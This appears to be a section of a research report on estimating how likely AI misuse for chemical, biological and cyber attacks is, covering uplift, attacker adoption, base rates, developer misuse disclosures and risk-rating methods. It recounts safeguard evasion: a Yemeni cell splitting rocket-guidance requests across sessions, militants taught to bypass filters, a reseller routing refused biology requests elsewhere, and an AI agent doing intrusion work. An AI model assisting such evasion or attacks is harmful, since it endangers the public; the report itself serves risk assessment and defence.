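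**Performance** is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, compared with the alternatives. Evidence about it comes from benchmarks, experiments, cost estimates and the uplift trials described earlier. Performance is also some evidence of whether an adversary would choose the model, because people have little reason to use a tool worse than what they already have. Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, who replied to the AI-written ones only a few percent less often than to those written by people. Someone who wanted to fake public opinion could therefore expect AI letters to work, but the experiment can't show how many people want to do that.

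Goldstein and Sastry also describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it didn't check whether the students could have found the same information with Google. It was evidence of plausibility, though some readers probably took it as evidence of performance.

**Observed use** is whether people actually misuse the system. Investigators try to establish who misused it, how, and how often. This is the most direct evidence, and it can correct bad guesses. In the 1980s, US analysts feared that if encryption source code became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

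Records of misuse, which the next section covers, leave out the people who hide best from investigators, and those people may differ from the ones who get caught. The records also describe past models and users, so a developer has none for a model it hasn't released. And they cover only people who chose to use the model, so they omit anyone who planned an attack with a different tool, or who wanted to carry one out and gave up.

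Together, the three stages provide evidence on most of the steps from choosing a model to misusing it successfully. Only observed use provides evidence of how many people attempt misuse, and none of the stages covers how many want to. Goldstein and Sastry accept that some uncertainty will always remain, and that the framework can't help with a malicious use nobody has thought of. It still helps identify what kind of evidence supports a claim. For example, a developer that calls misuse "likely" on the basis of red-teaming alone has shown only that misuse is possible.

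### Whether attackers would adopt the tool

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco, focus on how attackers choose tools. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they argue that many cyber benchmarks treat a model's success at a task as direct evidence of risk. A high score does make misuse more probable, but attackers also have practical reasons to adopt or ignore a tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four: whether it cuts costs, lets attackers hit many more targets at once, is usable by people with little skill, and helps attackers avoid detection.

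Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is their main example. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, so phishing should have increased after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the FBI recorded no notable rise in 2023, and an industry group that tracks phishing saw a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. This suggests that the work of writing emails never held phishers back. Phishers may not even want fluent writing, because some scammers deliberately send implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

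But reported phishing is an imperfect measure of adoption. Criminals could have used AI to write the same number of emails with less work, or to write better ones that fewer victims recognised and reported. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also say that adoption may have been slow.

For their case study, they tested whether chatbots could act as assistants to a hacker. They wrote 100 technical questions based on techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and phrased them neutrally, as a real attacker might. One asked how to search part of the Linux file system for API keys (codes that give programs access to online services) and other strings. They also wrote versions that revealed the malicious purpose, and ran everything five times on three frontier models of the time:

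| | Answered neutral questions | Answered when the purpose was clear | Correct answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, even though the models rarely refused and two of them were right about half the time. They judged that this kind of help saved attackers some time but didn't cut costs dramatically, increase the number of targets or improve evasion. It was also little use to complete novices, who wouldn't know what to ask.

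In terms of the chain, the share of questions answered is evidence about safeguards, and the share of correct answers is evidence about success. The conclusion depends on whether attackers would choose the tool and how much they would gain from it, and the researchers judged both without measuring them. They are right that a benchmark can't establish adoption. Their moderate rating is an opinion, but they gave reasons that others can check.

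The rating is also out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that risk would rise if models could automate the work that follows a break-in, which would save labour and let attackers scale up. In the espionage campaign described earlier, Claude Code did much of that work with little human direction. The same four adoption factors would now produce a much higher rating for that kind of misuse.

The speed of this change supports an objection that Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss. The objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will find useful, so it may be better to test for all of them and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers can't build defences against everything and have to set priorities. Both points seem right. A developer can test a capability before release, but can see evidence of adoption only after attackers have started using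 it. Low adoption is therefore a reason to work on other defences first, but a poor reason to stop testing.

### When a model creates attempts

A model could also increase the number of attempts by making an attack look easy enough that someone decides to try it. The chain so far omits this effect because it holds the number of attempts fixed and includes only the model's effect on what happens afterwards.

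NIST's appendix on chemical and biological risk lists perceived difficulty as one of the motivational barriers. Others include never having thought of using such a weapon, fear that investigators would identify the attacker, and moral or social norms. A model might also reduce the need for collaborators, who could refuse to help or go to the police.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Without the model, five people try each year and 1% succeed. Suppose five more people decide to try because the model seems helpful. All five newcomers use the model, a quarter of them get past its safeguards, and the rest give up. For simplicity, the newcomers are as able as the original five.

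| | Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 | 0.05 | – |
| Model doubles the chance of success, no new attempts | 5 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Model doesn't change the chance of success, five new attempts | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| Model does both | 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The model in the third row gives no real help, and an uplift trial would correctly show that it made no difference to people who tried. It still adds more than twice as many attacks as the second-row model does by doubling a user's chance of success. Overconfidence makes this case more plausible. In the study of novices on biology problems described earlier, people using AI who said they were completely sure of an answer were right less than half the time.

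When the model does both, it adds 0.03 attacks a year, more than the other two increases combined (0.0175), because the newcomers are also more likely to succeed. An assessor who multiplied the number of attempts from before the model existed by the new success rate would put the increase at 0.005, a sixth of the true figure.

The effect may be smaller than this. People who need a chatbot's encouragement are probably less skilled and less committed than those who would have tried anyway, so fewer of them would succeed. Some would otherwise have used a gun or a knife, and might do less harm by failing with a biological weapon. Others would expose themselves to the developer's monitoring. A good model could also discourage people by explaining accurately how much work is involved.

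Measuring the effect is difficult. NIST suggests that uplift studies record changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their results. A large rise in confidence without any improvement in results would suggest the situation in the third row. Changes in motivation are harder to interpret, because becoming keener to finish a harmless laboratory task doesn't make a volunteer keener to hurt anyone.

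*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses SaferAI's method to estimate how AI changes the risk from nine types of cyberattack. It lets the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all vary with AI capability. All four contributed to the estimated increase in risk, and none was the main cause across the nine types. By these estimates, an assessor who changes only the chance of success would miss a good part of the increase.

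The estimates came from people's judgements and from language models imitating experts, so they reflect what informed people expect rather than what attackers do. For one type of attack, nine human experts gave figures, then discussed and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100% while a count has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

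Even a rough range for the number of attempts is better than a single number, provided the assessor gives separate ranges for a world with the model and a world without it. If the two ranges are the same, the assessor has assumed that the model won't lead anyone to make an attempt, and should explain why.

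## What past attacks and recorded AI misuse say about likelihood

An assessor can estimate how many people will attempt an attack by looking at what groups did before AI models could help them, and at the misuse that developers and researchers have found since. Both records are short, and the second depends heavily on who looked for misuse and where they looked.

### Attacks before AI

Few non-state groups are known to have sought chemical or biological weapons, and most achieved little. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, sickening 751 people but killing nobody. Al-Qaeda took an interest in both kinds of weapon, and Islamic State used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States to war in Iraq in 2003, but over the next two decades terrorists produced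 only crude versions with low lethality, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*.

Most attackers use something simpler. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* suggests this is because terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

The main exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists, its own production plant and far more money than most terrorist groups. It would have ranked near the top of Zhang's matrix for organisation, money and time. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour. The attack injured thousands of people and killed 13, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, or 14, according to Transformer's *How worried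 should we be about AI biorisk?*. The cult also tried to make biological weapons, but there is no record of anyone dying from them.

Aum made sarin but released it badly, killing 14 people. Transformer reports that the attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands if members had carried out their original plan. This weakens the common argument that Aum's failures show these weapons are too difficult for terrorists, and that a few amateurs with a chatbot will probably do worse than a group with a chemical plant. Most evaluations of biological risk test whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen, so they might miss a model that mainly helps with planning an attack.

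### How little a quiet record rules out

Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the yearly chance that a non-state group kills at least 1,000 people with a chemical or biological weapon. No group is known to have done so in the past 50 years. If the yearly chance is *p* and never changes, the chance of 50 years without such an attack is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 50 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 10 years |
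|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 61% | 10% |
| 2% | 36% | 18% |
| 6% | 5% | 46% |

Fifty years without such an attack are almost certain if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and still unsurprising if it is 2%. They become hard to explain only at about 6% or more. This follows the statistical "rule of three", which says that after *n* years without an event, the yearly chance is probably below 3/*n*, here 3/50 or 6%. The record sets no lower limit. If such an attack would kill 10,000 people on average, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year at the top of the table (0.1%) and 600 at the bottom (6%), and the assessor can't tell from history which is closer to the truth.

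Adding one event hardly narrows the range. If the assessor lowers the threshold to include the Tokyo attack and treats it as the only such event in 50 years, a standard 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%. The interval also applies only to attacks of roughly the Tokyo attack's size. An attack that killed a thousand times as many people would probably need a different weapon, and perhaps a different kind of group.

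The number of trained biologists provides another check. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. If the country had awarded 10,000 a year since then, the graduates would together have lived about 3 million years since finishing their degrees. Because no deadlier attack has occurred in that time, the statistical rule of three implies that the chance of a given graduate carrying one out in a given year is probably below one in a million.

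That is reassuring about biologists. But if a model gave similar skills to a million other people who were no more inclined to misuse them, the same limit would allow up to one attack a year. These people might also be more inclined to attack than biologists are, since few people who want to commit mass murder spend a decade in training first.

All these calculations depend on the future resembling the past. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts systematically write and refine scenarios of catastrophe, then estimate the likelihood and damage of each one as an insurer would. This could uncover attacks that have no precedent. But the probabilities would still come from people's judgement, so the method is better for finding new scenarios than for narrowing the range of probability estimates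 for any one of them.

### What Anthropic found on its own systems

Most evidence of what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use comes from developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly using one model's answers to train another). The adversaries include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

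Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases. Unlike its earlier study of 832 banned accounts, this collection doesn't show what a typical case looks like or how common each kind is.

Hostile intent is easiest to see in the conventional weapons cases. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell's members hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, they went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

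The five biological cases are harder to interpret:

| Research | User | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, in the grant application described earlier | virologists using a reseller's platform; the work was planned for a military institute | filter blocked the grant application; the platform later sent refused requests to a rival's model |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | a researcher with credible institutional backing | filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help |
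| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | a reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | no block, because the work aimed to weaken the virus; Claude drafted the application in about an hour |
| A database of venom toxins and software for optimising them | a researcher in a state-supported programme, with a stated medical aim | largely no block |
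| Computer redesign of toxins | a researcher in a national programme, who had Claude keep progress reports vague | largely no block |

Anthropic built its earlier safeguards to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but these users were working scientists. Four of the five cases had a stated link to a state, and some users apparently had access to the viruses concerned. The filter worked as designed in the first two cases. It also worked as designed in the last two, because Anthropic had aimed it at known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were working on new compounds that don't spread from person to person. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone can't distinguish medical from harmful uses of such work, and that developers should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

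An estimate of likelihood depends largely on whether any of these scientists wanted to hurt people, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they did. The company treats their efforts to hide as a warning sign, but those in regions where it doesn't offer Claude would have had to get around its blocks even for harmless research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

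Scientists with good intentions can still contribute to a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed that their work was basic or defensive. In a state programme, the people who send requests to an AI model may not decide how the results are used, so an assessor would learn more about intent from intelligence on the institution than from the conversations.

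David Stiefel, a biosecurity policy director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, goes further in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026). He thinks the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI, though he warns against overreacting. He is clearly right about cyberattacks and rockets. For biological weapons, the five cases show that scientists doing risky research want to use leading models and will make some effort to get access. That raises the estimate for the step of choosing a model, but it is weak evidence about how many people want to carry out an attack.

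The cases also don't show that novices have stopped trying. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people. When a filter refuses such a person within the first minute, investigators have much less to write about than when a virologist exchanges thousands of messages with a model over several weeks.

### Boko Haram

Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria has killed more than 35,000 people, which leaves no doubt about the group's intent. In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published a study of the group's use of AI by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that fighters had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices, as reported in Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*.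 They said foreign Islamic State fighters introduced the tools from about 2023, bringing laptops and paid subscriptions and teaching members how to get past the safeguards.

Juelich had no records from the AI companies and no forensic evidence. She cautions that she can't tell whether AI made the group more effective, only that former members believed it did. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate or misremember, and those willing to talk may not be typical. Still, the study is one of the few sources on a terrorist group's use of AI that don't depend on a developer detecting the misuse.

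The study also shows how late such evidence arrives. The interviewees had last been involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they were describing much weaker models than today's. Their use of AI began about three years before the study came out. An assessor who looked for terrorist use of AI in 2024 would have found plenty of propaganda and might have concluded that terrorists weren't using AI for much else. Juelich thinks earlier assessors made this mistake.

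The group's use of AI has so far been conventional. Some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, but being open to an idea in an interview is very different from having a plan. Juelich (2026) acknowledges in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that known cases so far fall short of the mass-casualty attacks AI safety experts warn about. This fits the view that terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools. But chatbots are also cheap and easy to use, so that preference is a reason to expect terrorists to adopt AI quickly, even if they mostly use it to get better at attacks with guns and bombs. Extremists' use of AI will probably have cumulative rather than revolutionary results, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*.

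### Software flaws found and exploited

People don't use every harmful capability as soon as it exists. Software flaws offer a rough way to measure the gap between capability and use, because security firms track both the flaws that people find and the ones that attackers exploit. To take invented figures, if researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and, with AI's help, 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1% of each year's flaws, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

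In this example, attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws each year while the number of recorded flaws doubles, so they exploit 500 in the first year and 1,000 in the second. Exploitation has kept pace with discovery, and the fact that attackers leave 99% of recorded flaws alone does not by itself show that use lags far behind capability. If attackers had kept exploiting 500 flaws a year while researchers found twice as many, the share would have fallen to 0.5%.

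The number of exploited flaws is only a rough guide to harm, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. Attackers may also exploit some flaws only in later years, which would raise the share of flaws exploited, and defenders never notice some attacks. Such a pattern would not carry over easily to biology, where someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work.

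### What the records leave out

Developers can count only the misuse they detect. A company that finds 20 dangerous users in a year had 40 if it catches half of them, and 1,000 if it catches 2%. Developers rarely know what share they catch, because that depends on how many they missed. They also find more misuse where they look harder. Anthropic's 30-day search covered institutions linked to adversarial states, so it could not have found a lone extremist with no such links.

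Safeguards also affect who attempts misuse and which models they use. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that case concerned distillation. Strong safeguards may have deterred people, but the models were also new for much of the period, and careful users may have gone undetected. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya case, the platform's operator returned within days and then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Attempts on one company's models can therefore fall because people have switched to another's.

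Openly released models leave no central record of use, since people can run them on their own computers. By autumn 2026, users of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had posted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or free of safeguards. The count comes from research by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The group gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and three in five models failed its safety test. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists were using the models. Because private use can go unrecorded, that finding should lower an estimate of terrorist use only slightly.

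An assessor can partly correct for these gaps by combining sources that miss different people. Interviews with former members of a group can reveal use that a developer overlooked, and seized computers can show which open models the group had downloaded. If several sources turned up few attempts, a low estimate would be much easier to defend than one based on a single company's records.

### Predictions that events can test

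In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich, make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. Recording the predictions in advance makes it possible to check the judgement behind them later.

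In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that a "major" attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tokyo attack, which killed 14 people and severely injured 50, would have been large enough to qualify. Casper knows of no biological or chemical incident of that size involving AI, though he mentions a case in India in which people consulted models about toxic substances such as ricin.

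Casper expects the first major attack to use either an openly released model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He would be wrong if the attackers used a well-protected closed model, but years without an attack wouldn't test his prediction, because it is only about what kind of attack will come first. He is less specific about timing, and thinks that something will happen eventually and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two. The claim that something will happen eventually can't be refuted by any period without an attack, however long.

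Other forecasts are hard to score because they combine very different events. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he anticipated potentially another hack on the scale of the Hugging Face incident or a "societal-scale bioweapon incident" within a year. Another hack that large would fulfill the forecast without providing any evidence about biological weapons.

Even a forecast that gives a single event, a deadline and a probability takes a long time to test if the event is rare. If the chance of a major attack is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance of five years without one (0.9⁵), so five such years would be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate. Assessors would learn faster from forecasts about more frequent events, such as how many biological cases a developer will confirm in the next six months, as long as the developer doesn't change how it searches for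 them.

Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, so he expects an open model to match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Researchers can test this within weeks of a model's release, but it will be much harder to find out what attackers then do with the model.

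## How likelihood and severity are rated and combined

Assessors have to turn evidence about adversaries, uplift and past misuse into a judgement that a decision-maker can use. Some rate likelihood and severity with words such as "low" and "high" and look up the combination in a grid. Others sort written scenarios into a few zones, or estimate numbers and multiply them. The choice of method can change which adversary ranks highest, even when the evidence is the same.

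### NIST's scales and tables

Grids are common in computer security. NIST's SP 800-30 guide, from 2012, helps organisations assess risks to their information systems. It has a five-level scale, from very low to very high, for each part of an assessment, which organisations can use as a starting point and adapt. One of these parts is the adversary's capability, which NIST defines as its expertise, resources and opportunities.

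Suppose a hospital group wants to rate the risk over the next year from a criminal gang of about ten people who break into hospital networks, lock the files and demand a ransom. The table follows NIST's order, and the last column assumes the gang has an AI agent that can carry out much of a break-in.

| Step | Without the AI agent | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Moderate: enough skill and money for several successful attacks | High: sophisticated skills, several coordinated attacks |
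| Intent | Moderate: wants a foothold in the network, tries to stay hidden, will disrupt some services | Moderate |
| Targeting | Low: looks for easy victims within a class of valuable organisations | Low |
| Likelihood of starting an attack | Moderate: "somewhat likely" | High: "highly likely" |
| Likelihood that an attack, once started, does harm | High: the hospital has planned better defences but not installed them | High |
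| Overall likelihood | Moderate | High |
| Impact | High: could cost lives | High |
| Risk | Moderate | High |

NIST's tables give the overall likelihood and the final risk rating, but NIST has no table for turning capacity, intent and targeting into a likelihood of starting an attack. The assessor has to judge that step, and in this case that judgment decided the result. An assessor who thought the gang was already attacking as often as it could would have left that likelihood at Moderate, and the final rating would have stayed at Moderate too, even though the gang had a powerful new tool.

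Each level also has a range of scores out of 100. Moderate covers 21 to 79, so an AI model could raise a score from 25 to 75 without changing the rating, while a rise from 79 to 80 would change it. This is a serious weakness for measuring marginal risk, which is often a modest change from an uncertain starting point. NIST warns that where assessors place borderline cases can significantly affect priorities. A score of 75 also doesn't mean a 75% chance, because NIST's guide uses "likelihood" to mean a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement.

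NIST ties its likelihood levels to frequencies for accidents and natural disasters. "High", for example, means 10 to 100 times a year, and "very low" means less than once in ten years. For deliberate attacks it gives only phrases such as "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", so two assessors who both expect an attack about once in 20 years could choose different levels. NIST recognises the general problem and advises organisations to define each level clearly or illustrate it with examples.

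The tables work worst for rare catastrophes. If an assessor rates an attack as highly unlikely but its impact as very high, the grid gives a risk of Low. NIST's risk scale describes Low as an event that could be expected to have "a limited adverse effect", which does not fit a pandemic. On the impact scale, a single death can be enough for High, and there is only one level above that, so an attack that kills one patient and an attack that kills a million people are at most one level apart.

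These faults matter less to a hospital's security team, which mostly compares risks of a similar size. A developer that uses the scales for biological misuse would have to add higher severity levels and lower likelihood levels. It should also report both ratings alongside the combined one, so that readers can tell a rare catastrophe from a rare minor incident.

### Scenarios and zones

Some assessors do without a grid and describe how a particular harm could come about. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework that the lab wrote with the organisation Concordia AI. Analysts divide each scenario into three parts:

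- the deployment environment, meaning where and how people use the model;
- the threat source, meaning who or what would cause the harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

They then draw red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should tolerate, and yellow lines, which mark concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

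The division is useful because it makes analysts write down the access route, which isn't clear from test scores. But the three parts can be consistent with one another in a scenario that nobody would attempt. Unless analysts also ask how many people would try, they may place that scenario in the same zone as one that attracts dozens of attempts a year.

The lab's results show how hard it is to fill in all three parts. It tested 18 models available by July 2025, all now old, and placed none in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to say more. Its tests in this area covered hazardous knowledge, refusals and skill at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. They provided much evidence about the enabling capability but very little about the threat source. A later version,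 AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, concentrates on five areas, which include cyber offence but not biological and chemical misuse.

The European Union lets developers choose the method. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign the safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, including chemical, biological and cyber misuse. They can express the estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another suitable form, using words, numbers or both. One example in the code pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and another pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

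So a signatory must rate likelihood, but a single word such as "unlikely" is enough. That word could mean one chance in five or one in a million, and the code has no common scale for regulators to compare two companies' answers. The code also asks developers to use measurable tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates. A company could therefore estimate probability carefully and then base its decision almost entirely on capability. METR's (2025) example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter, also treats analysing a risk and deciding whether to accept it as separate stages.

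### Expected harm from three adversaries

Numbers avoid the wide categories, but the assessor then has to supply one for every factor. The simplest calculation multiplies the attempts made each year by the increase in the chance of success and by the damage from each success. The table takes the novices, scientists and state programmes from the earlier comparison of uplift and adds invented figures for attempts and damage:

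| | Novices | Trained scientists | State programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Increase in success, in percentage points | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Damage per success, in units | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Added harm a year | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Added harm a year if novices make 40 attempts | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

State programmes rank first, although they make only one attempt a decade. If novices made twice as many attempts, they would move from last place to first. Assessors are unlikely to have evidence good enough to distinguish 20 attempts a year from 40, because they count only the people somebody has detected. The ranking of states above scientists is no more certain. If states made an attempt every 13 years instead of every 10, their figure would fall to 0.23 and scientists would overtake them.

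The figure of 0.36 is also based on novices making 40 attempts with or without the model. If 20 of those attempts happened only because of the model, the yearly harm would rise from 0.02 (20 × 0.001) to 0.40 (40 × 0.01), an increase of 0.38. The correction is small here because novices rarely succeed without the model, but it would be much larger for an adversary who often does.

An average can also make very different dangers look alike. In the original figures, the model adds a successful novice attack about every five and a half years, doing one unit of damage, and a successful state attack about every 333 years, doing 100 units. A country that could recover from any number of small attacks but not from the large one might reasonably care more about states, even if novices had the higher average. To show this difference, an assessor can also give the chance that damage exceeds a stated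 amount.

The calculation is still worth doing because it shows that the ranking depends on the number of novice attempts, which a grid with "moderate" in every cell would not show. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on finding out more about that number rather than on measuring uplift more precisely.

### A quantitative model of cyber risk

In the SaferAI study of December 2025, Murray and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to nine types of cyberattack. They first combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that were realistic and historically common, and in which they expected AI to help. They described the attackers with RAND's five levels. The lowest level covers amateurs who send phishing emails. The middle levels include attackers who steal data, sell stolen passwords, overload websites, or use ransomware against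 small and large companies. The top levels cover attackers who sabotage small and large infrastructure, and leading states that conduct espionage.

For each scenario, the team first estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, assuming AI gave attackers no useful help. It took these baseline figures from police and government data, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate the chance of success, it divided an attack into up to 14 stages from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and multiplied together the chances of passing each stage, given success at the previous one.

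The team then connected these factors to something testers can measure, using two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty. An expert would then estimate, for example, how likely a ransomware gang would be to get into a small company's network if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

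Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The scenario of ransomware against small companies has ten factors, and the experts considered five tasks for each, so a full set came to 50 estimates. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

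Finally, a computer drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The result is a range of possible yearly damage.

An invented example shows why small changes in several factors can add up to a large one:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 21% |
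| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 47% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 | 11% |
| Yearly damage | $50 million | $118.8 million | 2.4 | |

No factor rises by more than half, but the yearly damage more than doubles. The last column shows each factor's share of that increase. Because the factors multiply, the team calculated each share by taking the logarithm of the factor's increase and dividing it by the sum of the logarithms for all the factors. A factor that grows fourfold therefore gets twice the share of one that doubles.

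### What the model found

Murray and colleagues calculated the risk for two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The second was a future AI that could solve every task in both. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that the second level is probably now the better guide.

With the AI of 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It rose further with an AI that could solve everything. The study found that neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of a change in expected damage, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would increase the risk of arrest.

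The team also checked whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this in the ransomware scenarios, since AI attracted more gangs to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. For infrastructure, the number of groups attacking large facilities grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities rose by less.

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the 2025 level of AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but at least part of the apparent fall comes from the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and pulled down the average.

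This also weakens the finding about attackers' levels. The scenarios differ in target and method as well as in the attacker's skill, so nine are too few to isolate the effect of skill. Eight of them also depend on simulated experts. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing showed the largest rise. The result is good reason not to assume that AI always helps amateurs most, but it doesn't show that skill makes no difference.

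Only one scenario used both human and simulated experts, which allows their estimates to be compared. Their estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of each other on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times as large. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

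Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the model can help people compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Even the direction should be treated with caution, because it may be wrong in two of the scenarios. The model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. The team suggests multiplying the risk estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, once developers have made them harder to defeat.

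The damage estimates probably also miss some of the worst cases. Experts asked for an average and a plausible range find it difficult to picture an extreme attack, and a few such attacks could account for much of the harm. Murray and colleagues propose modelling extreme attacks separately.

### Asking experts for the total

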